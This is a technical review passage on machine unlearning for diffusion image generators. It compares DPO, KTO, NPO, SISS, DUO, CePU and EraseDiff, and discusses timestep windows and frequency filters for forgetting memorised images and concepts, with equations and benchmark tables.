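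| Method | FID (lower is better) | SSCD (lower means more forgetting) | Aesthetic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 359.79 | 0.131 | 3.079 |
| SISS | 23.42 | 0.336 | 4.094 |
| DPO | 20.58 | 0.369 | 5.128 |
| KTO | 23.48 | 0.363 | 5.355 |

DPO and KTO avoided the collapse caused by plain gradient ascent and produced nearly as much forgetting as SISS. All three brought SSCD well below 0.5, the threshold for significant copying. DPO's FID was nearly 3 points better than SISS's and only about 1 point worse than the 19.61 listed for naive deletion. On this test, the weakness described above did not show up as a loss of general quality.

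The clearest advantage of the preference methods is the aesthetic quality of the picture that replaces the forgotten face. Its aesthetic score was 4.1 after SISS and more than 5 after either DPO or KTO. Naive deletion scored 6.1, but its picture was still essentially the original photograph. When the restoration started from timestep 500, where less of the face survives, KTO had a lower SSCD than SISS (0.289 against 0.299) and a higher aesthetic score (5.9 against 4.8). DPO had an SSCD of 0.313 and an aesthetic score of 5.1.

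The main differences are too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. Over five runs, SSCD from timestep 250 had a standard deviation of 0.002 for both SISS and KTO, and the aesthetic score had one of about 0.06. The FIDs of SISS and KTO, however, are too close to tell apart. The runs all used the same six faces, so they do not show how the methods would rank on other faces.

Park and Park also tested each method at only one setting. They used the settings of Alberti and colleagues without further tuning. DPO produced slightly less forgetting than SISS and a better FID, but a somewhat gentler run of SISS might have done the same. Showing that one method is better would require varying $\beta$ for DPO and the gradient ratio for SISS, then comparing their quality at equal SSCD.

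Park and Park tested gradient ascent under easier conditions than the other methods. The others deleted the faces one after another from the same model, so any damage could accumulate. Gradient ascent would have erased everything in such a sequence, so Park and Park restarted it from the pretrained model for each face. It still collapsed, so the contrast with DPO and KTO is stronger than it appears in the table.

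The published table also gives the pretrained model an SSCD of 1.257, which must be an error because this similarity score cannot exceed 1. The number matches the negative log-likelihood that Alberti and colleagues report for the forget faces before unlearning, so it was probably entered in the wrong column. The error does not affect the scores for the unlearning methods.

A second comparison, on a latent diffusion model of the same faces, has more serious errors. An FID of 28.630 appears for unmodified DPO, modified DPO and unmodified KTO. The same sequence of three scores, 0.372, 0.630 and 4.880, also appears three times, under different methods and starting timesteps. At least some of these entries must be copying mistakes, and readers cannot tell which from the table, so it cannot show whether DPO or KTO works as well on latent models.

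## Where the preferred image comes from, and doing without one

DPO trains a model to favour one image over another, but a deletion request supplies only the image to be removed. The developer therefore has to find a preferred image or use a method that doesn't need one. The choice of preferred image affects what the model forgets, because DPO acts on whatever distinguishes the two images, including features unrelated to the request.

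### Retain images, samples and edited twins

The denoising loss adds up squared errors over pixels. If $L_i$ is the part that comes from pixel $i$, the gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is proportional to

$$\sum_i \Big[\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta; x_r) - \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta; x_f)\Big]$$

If the program adds the same noise to both images, regions that were identical stay identical, so their gradients roughly cancel. The match isn't exact because the network's prediction for each pixel also depends on the rest of the picture. In the regions that differ, the model gets better at the preferred version and worse at the unwanted one.

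If the image to be removed is a portrait of a woman in front of a red barn, a random retain image, such as a man in an office, differs from it almost everywhere. The pair therefore pushes the model away from the woman, the barn and the daylight. Over a run with many retain images, their individual features average out, which leaves the contrast between the portrait and a typical retain image. That is a reasonable target when the removal request covers the whole photograph. Park and Park used random retain images in their DPO test on single faces.

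The preferred images have to be varied. If the unwanted face wears glasses and none of the preferred faces do, the model can widen the gap by getting worse at generating glasses, which would harm every retained face that has them. Using the same preferred image throughout the run is also risky, since the model might memorise it.

The developer can instead generate the preferred image with the model, for example from the same prompt. This works even when the training data is gone, and the two images usually share a subject, so the contrast is narrower. The model already denoises its own samples well, so the descent half of DPO should change little. But a memorised prompt may produce only copies of the training image. If the preferred image is an exact copy, the two gradients cancel and the pair has no effect.

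An edited twin is the same picture with one thing changed, such as the same barn and pose with a different woman. The gradient ascent then acts almost entirely on the edited region. This is ideal for removing a feature but less suitable for deleting a whole photograph, because DPO leaves what the model has memorised of the barn, the pose and the light nearly unchanged. That might satisfy the woman in the portrait, but probably not a photographer who owns the copyright.

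A little evidence for this comes from single faces. Kim and colleagues compared six methods on CelebA-HQ, including Prompt-Free, which uses edited surrogates of the unwanted images. Over a run of 50 deletions, similarity to the deleted face (SSCD) immediately after each deletion averaged 0.45 for Prompt-Free and 0.37 for SISS, and FID was 19.7 for Prompt-Free and 21.7 for SISS. Prompt-Free also forgot the least of the six methods in longer runs. It is not a preference method, and it differs from SISS in more than its surrogates, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how edited twins would behave under DPO.

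### How Direct Unlearning Optimization builds its pairs

The most fully developed example of using an edited copy of the unwanted image as the preferred one is Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), which Park and colleagues designed for text-to-image models. DUO removes concepts such as nudity and violence, not individual training images. The model generates the unwanted images itself, so none of them are training images.

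Park and colleagues start from the problem that a single unwanted picture doesn't show which of its features to remove. A model that unlearns a picture of a naked woman in a forest may also lose the ability to draw women or forests. Generating a second picture with the unsafe word in the prompt replaced doesn't reliably fix this, because the person, the pose and the background often change too. The pair then doesn't single out nudity as the feature to remove.

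They therefore used SDEdit, a technique that partly noises a picture and denoises it under new instructions. For nudity, the procedure was:

1. Generate a picture from the prompt "naked".
2. Add noise up to 75% of the maximum timestep, which erases the details but keeps the coarse layout.
3. Denoise it with the prompt "dressed", and with "naked" as a negative prompt, from which guidance steers away.
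4. Run a nudity detector on both pictures, and generate them again if the unsafe one contains no nudity or the safe one does.

They made 256 pairs this way. In tests with 1 to 1,024 pairs, the results improved up to about 64 pairs and changed little after that. The strength of the edit also seems to matter little. Patel and colleagues, who later built pairs by the same method, found that changing the amount of noise only marginally affected nudity removal and the model's other pictures.

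The training combines DPO on these pairs with the penalty mentioned earlier on changes to the model's prediction on pure noise. The shared background protects forests and women, but the pairs contain no bicycles or kitchens, so DPO alone does not specifically protect those. The penalty helps because the model starts every picture from pure noise. When Park and colleagues removed it and set $\beta$ low, pictures made from ordinary captions became unrecognisable. With the penalty, the same $\beta$ gave plausible pictures and blocked about as much nudity.

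DUO also leaves the layers that read the prompt unchanged. Many earlier methods altered the model's response to particular words, and attackers got around them with synonyms or meaningless strings that had a similar effect. Against several such attacks, DUO blocked nudity in nearly 90% of cases. Its FID on 30,000 ordinary captions was 13.59 with $\beta = 250$, compared with 13.52 for the original model, and the score for matching captions fell only from 30.95 to 30.84. (The published table gives a caption score of 19.88 for the milder setting, $\beta = 500$, which is probably a misprint.)

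Violence was harder to remove. A single run did not work well, so Park and colleagues trained four separate sets of small add-on weights, for blood, suffering, guns and horror, and merged them. FID rose from 13.37 with $\beta = 1{,}000$ to 18.28 with $\beta = 500$, so the developer has less room to strengthen the removal before other images get worse. Park and colleagues also warn that DUO may affect harmless things that look very similar to the removed concept.

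The defence rate has a weakness too, because it counts completely corrupted images as successes when the detector finds no nudity in them. DUO produced such images under an attack that has access to the model's weights and learns a new token from unsafe pictures.

If a developer tries to make a twin of a single training image, a model that has memorised the image may restore it from the noisy version, especially if the prompt is the memorised caption. The supposed twin would then be another copy. The developer could use a copy detector to catch this, as DUO used a nudity detector. An unconditional face model has no prompt to steer the edit, so the developer would need a second model for that step.

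### Preference unlearning in few-step models

Patel and colleagues applied preference unlearning directly to few-step models, which developers distil from slower ones. This took about 15 minutes on one GPU. The alternative is to unlearn in the slow model and distil it again, and one distillation method takes 32 GPU-hours.

As noted earlier, the noise error that DPO uses does not always track the error in a few-step model's picture. A latent consistency model, a common few-step design, outputs

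$$f_\theta(x_t, t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,x_t + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,\hat{x}_0$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is the ordinary estimate of the clean image and the two coefficients depend on the timestep. The pixel from the earlier examples has a true value of 0.8, a noisy value of 0.88 and true noise of 0.5. If $c_{\text{skip}}$ were 0.2 and $c_{\text{out}}$ were 0.9, the correct noise would give an output of 0.896, while a wrong prediction of 0.58 would give exactly 0.8. DPO could then raise the noise error on an unwanted image and make the output more accurate.

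This mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Patel and colleagues also tried a reward based on the error in the output image itself, which avoids the mismatch, but the model still unlearned poorly. They argue that the reward must also reflect how these models generate images. Consistency training teaches a model to predict the same final image from neighbouring noise levels, and neither of the simpler rewards reflects this.

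Their method, Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning (CePU), keeps the DPO formula but replaces the denoising loss with a consistency error:

$$C(\theta; x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert f_\theta(x_t, t) - f_\theta(x_{t'}, t')\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The timestep $t'$ is slightly lower than $t$, and both noisy images come from the same picture and noise. Training lowers this error on the preferred image and raises it on the unwanted one, relative to the reference model. A second loss keeps the model's predictions on the preferred images, under their own prompts, close to those of the original model.

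The theory behind this is stronger for the preferred image than for the unwanted one. The error in the final image is the sum of the differences between successive predictions, so it is small if all the differences are small. But large differences can cancel, as +1 and −1 do, so raising them does not guarantee a worse copy of the unwanted image. Patel and colleagues leave out the terms that account for this cancellation because computing them would require the whole generation path, and they describe the resulting reward as heuristic.

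The method was tested on two distilled versions of the DreamShaper model. The table shows how often a detector recognised Angelina Jolie, the person the method was meant to remove, and how often it recognised other celebrities. SafetyDPO is another adaptation of DPO to unlearning.

| Method | Version 8: Jolie | Version 8: others | Version 7: Jolie | Version 7: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% | 69.1% |
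| DPO | 0% | 8.6% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| DUO | 0% | 26.2% | 28.1% | 42.2% |
| SafetyDPO | 0% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 54.3% |
| CePU | 0% | 55.1% | 18.8% | 49.6% |

On version 8, ordinary DPO removed Jolie completely but also removed most of the other celebrities. On version 7, every preference method left some of her likeness in the model. CePU had the best balance on both versions, although on version 7 SafetyDPO preserved more of the other celebrities but removed less of Jolie. DUO is a fairer comparison than ordinary DPO because it has a separate loss to protect other outputs.

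To test nudity removal, Patel and colleagues counted exposed body parts in pictures made from six sets of attack prompts. On DreamShaper version 8, the count fell from 3,120 to 260 with DPO, 301 with DUO and 130 with CePU. On SD-Turbo, it fell from 876 to 60, 98 and 6 respectively. Standard DPO removed more than 90% of the detections on both models, though CePU removed more. Patel and colleagues derived the new reward for consistency models, but it evidently also works on SD-Turbo, which is not one.

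These tests remove people and concepts across many pictures. They don't measure whether a few-step model can forget one photograph of Jolie and still draw her.

### NPO, or DPO without the preferred term

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, avoided the choice of a preferred example by leaving it out. Their method, NPO, was for language models, where the forget set consists of answers $y$ that the model should no longer give. Deleting the preferred answer's term from DPO and rescaling gives

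$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The ratio of probabilities starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. With $\beta = 1$, NPO's loss starts at about 1.39 and approaches its lower bound of zero, whereas the loss that gradient ascent minimises, $\log p_\theta(y)$, has no lower bound. The bound on NPO's loss does not limit how far the model can move, because the probability of the answer can keep shrinking indefinitely.

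The gradient shows why the movement slows down. It equals the gradient of the ascent loss times a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y)^\beta}{p_\theta(y)^\beta + p_{\text{ref}}(y)^\beta}$$

$W$ starts at 1, so the first step is exactly a gradient ascent step. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to 0.67 when the answer is half as likely as it was at the start, 0.18 when it is a tenth as likely, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundredth as likely.

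As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 everywhere and NPO turns into gradient ascent. The loss gives the same result. If $u$ is the logarithm of the probability ratio, then for small $\beta$

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta u}\right) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + u$$

The first term does not depend on the model, and $u$ is the ascent loss minus a constant.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, the weights' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Running ten times as long therefore moves the weights about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but eventually adds only a roughly fixed distance under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget examples are nearly perpendicular to one another and no more numerous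 than the input dimensions.

### What NPO did for language models

Their main experiments used TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on all the authors, made it forget some of them, and used a statistical test to compare it with a model never trained on those authors. They counted forgetting as meaningful if the p-value was above 0.05, which meant the test found no significant difference between the two models.

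In the test of forgetting 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at its sixth step and then deteriorated drastically, while NPO reached a stable plateau. In the 10% test, only NPO with an added retain loss achieved meaningful forgetting while keeping most of the model's general ability.

The retain loss also improved forgetting at moderate weights. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 brought the model closer to the retrained one, but raising it to 5 moved the model away again. Gradient ascent tended to leave gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which leaves fluent but wrong answers much like those of a model never trained on the authors.

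Their DPO results illustrate a badly chosen preferred response. The DPO-based methods and one other method trained the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors, and it then gave similar replies to common-sense questions. The model had learned to refuse questions in general instead of forgetting particular people. NPO has no replacement answer that could spread to other questions.

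*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) criticised NPO for measuring progress against the reference model. A strongly memorised answer must become much less likely before the model resembles one retrained without it, whereas a weakly memorised answer may need little change. NPO lowers the likelihood of each answer relative to its starting value, so it can spend too much effort on the weakly memorised one. NPO's weighting doesn't correct this early in the run, because every example starts with a weight of 1, however well the model has memorised it.

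SimNPO, an alternative to NPO, drops the reference model. The weight it gives each answer depends on the current model's log-probability for that answer, divided by the answer's length so that long and short answers are comparable. On the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors, SimNPO came closer to the retrained model than NPO did, and NPO's shortfall was visible on the strongly memorised examples.

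### NPO with a denoising loss

For an image generator, the implicit reward replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio, just as it does in DPO:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\, r_\theta(x_f)\big)\Big]$$

A gradient descent step on this loss is a gradient ascent step on the forget image, multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta r_\theta(x_f))$. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to 0.24 once the denoising loss has risen by 2, and to 0.013 once it has risen by 5. Each noisy image needs two forward passes, one through each model, whereas a DPO pair needs four.

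In the single-pixel example, with the same step size as before, sixty steps of NPO with $\beta = 1$ raise the squared error from 0.04 to about 3.9, while plain ascent raises it to 3,708. NPO prevents the explosion, but 3.9 is still about four times the average error of a network that always predicts zero noise. A developer would need to use a larger $\beta$ or stop the run earlier to avoid over-forgetting.

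The criticism by Fan and colleagues carries over to images. Suppose the typical loss on unseen photographs is 0.06, and the model's loss is 0.01 on a memorised image and 0.05 on another training image. With $\beta = 40$, NPO's weight on each image falls to 0.24 once its loss has risen by 0.05. The memorised image then has the typical loss for an unseen photograph, 0.06, but the other has a loss of 0.10, so the model has over-forgotten it. An image version of SimNPO could tie the weight to the loss itself, so that ascent fades near 0.06 for both, but Fan and colleagues tested only language models.

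NPO also protects other images only by slowing the ascent. The natural remedy is to add naive deletion, as Zhang and colleagues added a retain loss. This could avoid a weakness of DPO, where descent on the retain image fades along with ascent on the forget image. With NPO plus a retain loss, only the ascent fades, and the retain images keep their full weight to the end of the run.

That argument rests on the formulas, since there appears to be no published test of NPO for deleting single training images. Shi and colleagues don't include it among the data-unlearning methods they review, and Kim and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Park and Park discuss NPO but tested DPO and KTO instead.

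The closest evidence comes from Patel and colleagues, who dropped the preferred term from CePU to remove whole classes of objects. They reasoned that an object such as a church has no obvious preferred counterpart, which is also true of most photographs in deletion requests. Across ten classes, a classifier's average accuracy on the removed class fell from 64.1% to 0%, while its accuracy on the other classes fell only from 62.2% to 60.9%. FADE, the strongest competing method in their main comparison, reached 0.1% and 59.3%. But Patel and colleagues used the consistency error instead of the denoising loss, and kept the second loss that protects other outputs. Removing every church also requires much less precision than removing one photograph of a church.

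### Diffusion-NPO is a different method

*Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) has almost the same name as the NPO of Zhang and colleagues, but its purpose is to make generated pictures more attractive. It takes pairs of pictures that people have ranked, swaps the order, and trains a second set of weights to favour the worse picture. It therefore needs a complete pair, whereas the NPO of Zhang and colleagues uses only the unwanted example.

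During classifier-free guidance, the second set of weights makes the prediction without the prompt, so guidance also pushes the picture away from what people dislike. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the ImageReward score from 0.11 to 0.20, and to as much as 0.35 when combined with Diffusion-DPO. *Self-NPO* (2025) achieves a similar effect without human rankings by training the second set of weights on the model's own partly finished pictures.

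Diffusion-NPO does not delete data. If a developer used it against a memorised photograph, the second set of weights would become better at producing the photograph, and the original weights would still contain it. The shared name has already caused confusion. Park and Park's introduction cites Diffusion-NPO as an example of unlearning by fine-tuning, although their appendix correctly describes it as an alignment method.

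## Which noise levels and image details to forget

SISS, DPO and KTO limit how hard a run pushes the model away from the forget image, but they push equally at every noise level and every scale of detail. The program draws timesteps uniformly from the whole range, and the denoising loss counts errors in skin texture as heavily as errors in the shape of the face. At a low timestep the picture is almost fully visible, so the network only has to remove a little noise, which it does in much the same way for every picture. Raising its error there does little to remove the face and tends to spoil the output.

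### Three phases of generation

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, studied what a diffusion model contributes at each noise level. They added noise to a photograph, let a trained model denoise it, and compared the result with the original. The similarity depended on the signal-to-noise ratio, $\gamma_t^2/\sigma_t^2$. Below 0.01, the two pictures shared only broad features such as the colour scheme. Between 0.01 and 1, they shared recognisable content, and above 1 they looked identical. The single pixel in the earlier examples had a ratio of 0.56, in the middle range.

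The names for the two boundaries come from *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024). At the speciation time $t_S$, the broad category of an unfinished picture, such as horses or cars, becomes fixed. Biroli and colleagues located this time in a simple mathematical model by copying an unfinished sample, completing both copies with different random noise, and checking whether the two ended in the same category. At the collapse time $t_C$, which comes later in generation and so at a lower timestep, the picture becomes bound to one particular training image. Their analysis assumes a network that fits its training set perfectly, so a real model may never collapse in this sense.

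Park and Park combine the two accounts into three phases and set $t_S = 750$ and $t_C = 250$, out of 1,000 timesteps:

| Phase | Timesteps | What the model settles |
|---|---|---|
| I | 750 to 1,000 | Coarse layout and general kind of picture |
| II | 250 to 750 | Identity of the individual image |
| III | 0 to 250 | Fine detail |

The accounts partly conflict. Choi and colleagues say the last phase only cleans up the picture, whereas Biroli and colleagues say memorisation happens then. Park and Park argue that a picture is already heading for a training image by the time it collapses, so unlearning has to act earlier.

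The two boundaries are also rough. Park and Park's summary of earlier work gives values from 500 to 800 for $t_S$ and from 100 to 259 for $t_C$. The same timestep can also correspond to different amounts of noise in different models. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to 0.01 at about timestep 675 on the face model's schedule, but at about 935 in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which adds noise more slowly.

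*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides good independent evidence that the middle noise levels matter most for copying. In its experiments, 92.2% of the samples from a model trained on 1,000 small photographs were copies, while a model trained on 50,000 made none. When the second model replaced the first at middle noise levels only, copying fell to 0%, and the opposite swap raised it from 0% to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise made almost no difference. On the face model's schedule, the paper's middle range would run from about timestep 40 to 650.

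The levels within that range with the highest risk of copying depend on the dataset. For a set of 1,024 small greyscale faces, Dodson and colleagues put them at about timesteps 125 to 325. Leaving timesteps 100 to 350 out of training cut copying from 75% to 9%. A window starting at timestep 250 would miss more than half of the 125 to 325 range. However, these models memorised most of a tiny dataset, and a single memorised image in a large dataset may behave differently.

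### Restricting the forget loss

Park and Park change the forget term in two ways, and both can be added to any objective covered so far. The first is to draw the timestep for forget images only from a chosen window $W$, which runs from 250 to 750 for models without prompts and from 750 to 1,000 for prompted models.

The second change is a low-pass filter $F$, which keeps the broad variations across a picture and removes the fine ones. With both changes, the loss on the forget set becomes

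$$L_A^{W,F}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in W,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert F\big(\epsilon_\theta(a_t, t) - \epsilon\big)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The network still receives the ordinary noisy image, because the filter acts only on the error in its prediction. The program converts the error into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform, sets those beyond a cutoff radius to zero, and converts the result back.

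Suppose the errors in four neighbouring pixels are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which is an average of 0.2 plus a fine alternation of ±0.1. The filter removes the alternation and leaves 0.2 in every pixel, so the sum of squared errors falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The gradient with respect to the four predictions changes from (0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Ascent then pushes all four predictions equally in the same direction and no longer amplifies the alternation directly.

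Park and Park's usual cutoff is 0.15, but they don't give its unit. Leghettas and Püschel read it as cycles per pixel, which would mean the forget loss uses only about 7% of the frequencies.

### Evidence for the choices

Park and Park studied models without prompts, beginning with a toy diffusion model of points arranged in two half-moons. Ascent at low timesteps made the other samples worse without removing the chosen points. Ascent at middle timesteps worked best for removing individual points.

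They then ran ordinary SISS on the CelebA-HQ faces and measured the gradient on the forget images before and after. It had grown most at the middle timesteps. This shows where unlearning had changed the model most, but not that the change was needed there. For a third measurement, they used a network that extracts visual features to compare noisy versions of a face with clean faces. As the noise fell, similarity to the original face rose sharply in the last phase, while similarity to other faces did not. Park and Park conclude that unlearning has to act before that rise. A pixel-by-pixel comparison did not show the same pattern.

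The argument for forgetting at high noise levels in prompted models is based on guidance. For memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion v1.4, the gap between the predictions with and without the prompt peaks above timestep 750. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, tested starting guidance late. For one prompt, starting it at timestep 779 still produced the memorised picture, but starting it one denoising step later, at 759, produced a new one. The prompt therefore seems to trigger memorisation early in generation.

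The switch point varies, though. Jain and colleagues found values from about 650 to 800 in Stable Diffusion v1.4, depending on the prompt and the starting noise. In a version 2.1 model fine-tuned on a small dataset, it was always 500, so a window from 750 to 1,000 would cover only half the relevant timesteps. Park and Park also tried an adaptive window, which starts at the first local minimum of the guidance gap during generation. Its median starting point was 761, and its results were similar to the fixed window's.

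Work on removing whole concepts or classes doesn't support one fixed window of timesteps. In a *SPARE* (2026) experiment that swapped prompts midway through generation, the timesteps that mattered depended strongly on the concept. *Unleashing Uncertainty* (2025) removes a class by concentrating the forget loss on low-noise steps, on the grounds that class-specific information is clearest there. This is the opposite of Park and Park's choice for prompted models.

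The filter has more direct support. Park and Park measured how much of each picture's variation lay at each spatial frequency. Retain images kept the same profile after unlearning, but the pictures that replaced the forgotten faces had too much variation at high frequencies. In restorations from timestep 250, applying forgetting to the low frequencies gave the highest aesthetic score (5.55, compared with 4.37 for the middle frequencies and 4.14 for the high ones) and the lowest SSCD (0.33). Tightening the filter at first and loosening it during the run improved both scores slightly.

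### A proposition that assumes most of its conclusion

Park and Park also offer a theoretical argument. They score a method by how much it changes the model inside the chosen region of timesteps or frequencies, minus a constant $b$ times how much it changes the model outside. If $J$ is this score, restricted unlearning beats unrestricted unlearning by at least

$$J_{\text{restricted}} - J_{\text{full}} \ge \Big[(\mu^2 - 1)(1-\lambda) + b\,(1-\eta^2)\,\lambda\Big]\,D$$

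Here $D$ is the total change that unrestricted unlearning makes, and $\lambda$ is the share of it that falls outside the region. The proof assumes that restriction makes the change at least $\mu \ge 1$ times as large inside the region and at most $\eta \le 1$ times as large outside. These assumptions already imply that a score that rewards change inside and penalises change outside will be at least as high with restriction as without it, so the formula adds only the size of the gain.

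The proposition also cannot identify the right region. Park and Park measured $\mu^2$ as 1.25 for the low-noise window, 1.50 for the middle window and 1.31 for the high-noise window, so the first assumption holds even for the window they advise against. The second assumption concerns the change that unrestricted unlearning makes outside the region, but they checked it by comparing the change outside each region with the change inside it. The score also counts any change inside the region as forgetting, even one that only ruins the picture.

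### Results on faces

The stronger evidence for restriction comes from experiments. The table compares each method without and with both restrictions on the six CelebA-HQ faces. SSCD and the aesthetic score are measured on pictures restored from timestep 250.

| Method | FID | SSCD | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 359.79 → 375.18 | 0.131 → 0.113 | 3.079 → 3.699 |
| SISS | 23.42 → 23.65 | 0.336 → 0.345 | 4.094 → 5.520 |
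| DPO | 20.58 → 21.15 | 0.369 → 0.344 | 5.128 → 5.614 |
| KTO | 23.48 → 23.58 | 0.363 → 0.373 | 5.355 → 5.470 |

The restrictions helped SISS most, raising the quality of its replacement pictures from well below that of the preference methods to about the same level, with almost no loss of forgetting. This gain is more than twenty times the standard deviation over five runs. KTO, which started with the best pictures, gained only 0.115, about twice the standard deviation. Three chatbots also rated SISS's faces as more realistic with the restrictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave 0.13 without them and 0.83 with them.

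FID got slightly worse for every method, but for SISS and KTO the difference is within the variation between runs. Restriction also seems to protect similar faces. Park and Park restored the five nearest neighbours of each forgotten face. The restored images had an average aesthetic score of 6.39 before unlearning, 6.24 after SISS and 6.45 after restricted SISS.

Gradient ascent still collapsed, because limiting where it acts does not stop it from diverging there.

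Shared weights probably explain much of the forgetting in the table, because a restoration from timestep 250 runs the network almost entirely below the window, at noise levels where the restricted forget loss never trained it. Park and Park measured some leakage outside the middle window. On a scale where the change inside it is 1, the change was 0.25 below it and 0.70 above it. The network's handling of fine detail therefore changed less, which may be why the pictures look better. Restorations from timestep 500 pass through half of the window, and for these, restricting the loss improved both SSCD and the aesthetic score for SISS, DPO and KTO. With SISS, SSCD fell from 0.299 to 0.282 and the aesthetic score rose from 4.8 to 6.1.

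On a latent diffusion model of faces, restricted SISS improved FID from 17.80 to 16.96. The aesthetic score rose from 4.60 to 5.08 in restorations from timestep 250, but fell from 5.09 to 4.96 in those from timestep 500. The benefit was less consistent in this model than in the pixel model.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

Park and Park restricted SISS to timesteps above 750 and tested it on the 45 memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The restricted version removed the copies in fewer unlearning steps than ordinary SISS and succeeded on more prompts. For a caption about a young hippo, the difference was visible within the first two unlearning steps. The restricted version also removed nudity faster in a test of concept unlearning.

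The filter increased the computing time for a run of fixed length by 6%, from 298 to 316 seconds. Faster forgetting could save more time than the filter adds if the developer stops the run earlier. The adaptive window needs another 55 seconds of sampling before training starts, with no clear benefit.

The gains were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model built on a transformer. Park and Park could not readily get this model to reproduce memorised images, so they measured how similar its outputs were to the training images for the same prompts. With the original prompts, SSCD was 0.421 after SISS and 0.362 after restricted SISS, while CLIP-IQA barely changed (0.886 and 0.890). Both similarities are below the usual threshold for copying, so the test is weak evidence about removing an image that the model has memorised.

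Leghettas and Püschel tested the same restrictions on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a forget loss that trains the model towards a replacement picture instead of raising its error. This time the restrictions nearly prevented forgetting. Depending on the replacement, the average SSCD stayed at 0.44 or 0.53, and 27 to 41 of the 48 memorised images still appeared as copies. Forgetting stopped after the first eight steps, presumably because the loss was never applied at the lower noise levels, through which the memorised images could return. This result doesn't contradict that of Park and Park, who designed the restrictions for methods that raise the loss, but it shows that the high-noise window is not enough for every method.

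The filter worked better without the window. When Leghettas and Püschel ignored the finest detail at every noise level, average CLIP-IQA rose from 0.68 to 0.79, while SSCD rose only from 0.068 to 0.082. The pictures matched their prompts slightly less well. An automatic search for a better loss also gave the finest detail very little weight on this model. On CIFAR-10, however, the filter weakened forgetting, raising SSCD from 0.368 to 0.397, probably because photographs of 32 by 32 pixels have too little fine detail for the filter to protect.

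## Giving the model a new target instead of pushing it away

A filter or a timestep window limits where ascent acts, but neither specifies what the network should predict at a noisy version of the forget image. Under plain ascent, any prediction further from the true noise improves the objective. DPO and KTO don't specify a target either. They train the network on noisy versions of a second image, but at noisy versions of the forget image they only raise the error.

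The alternative is to choose a replacement prediction $v$ and train the network towards it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(a_t, t) - v\rVert^2\,\right]$$

This loss has a minimum, so the updates shrink as the prediction approaches $v$. The quality of the result depends on how sensible a target $v$ is.

### EraseDiff and random noise

Wu, Le and colleagues, in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, designed EraseDiff to remove whole classes and concepts. Their main version uses the network's own prediction for a different class as the target. An unconditional face model has no classes to borrow from, so the tests on single images use a variant whose target is a list $u$ of random numbers between 0 and 1:

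$$L_{X\setminus A}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon,u}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(a_t,t) - u\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The program draws new numbers every time, so the network can't match them. Its best response is to predict their average, 0.5, for every pixel value. The denoising loss on the forget image is then 1.25 per pixel value, so it no longer runs away as it does under ascent. But 1.25 is worse than the chance level of 1.0, and much worse than a retrained model's loss on the missing face would be. Putting a prediction of 0.5 into the formula for the clean image gives

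$$\hat{x}_0 = a + \frac{\sigma_t}{\gamma_t}(\epsilon - 0.5)$$

which is the forget image, somewhat darkened, with all the noise still in it. EraseDiff therefore trains the network to stop denoising near this image, and the shared weights can carry that habit to other faces.

The weight $\lambda$ changes at every step. The program first takes a few trial steps on the forget loss to estimate how low it could go. If $g$ is the gap between the current forget loss and that value, the weight is

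$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \eta - \frac{\nabla g\cdot\nabla L_{X\setminus A}}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant. This is the smallest correction to the retain gradient that still reduces $g$ at a set rate. If training on the retain set already does so, the weight is zero, and if the two gradients conflict, the weight grows until the forget loss falls anyway. SISS has the opposite priority, since its 10% rule protects the retain loss and leaves forgetting without a guarantee. Under EraseDiff the retain loss can rise, and it will when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions or the retain gradient is comparatively short.

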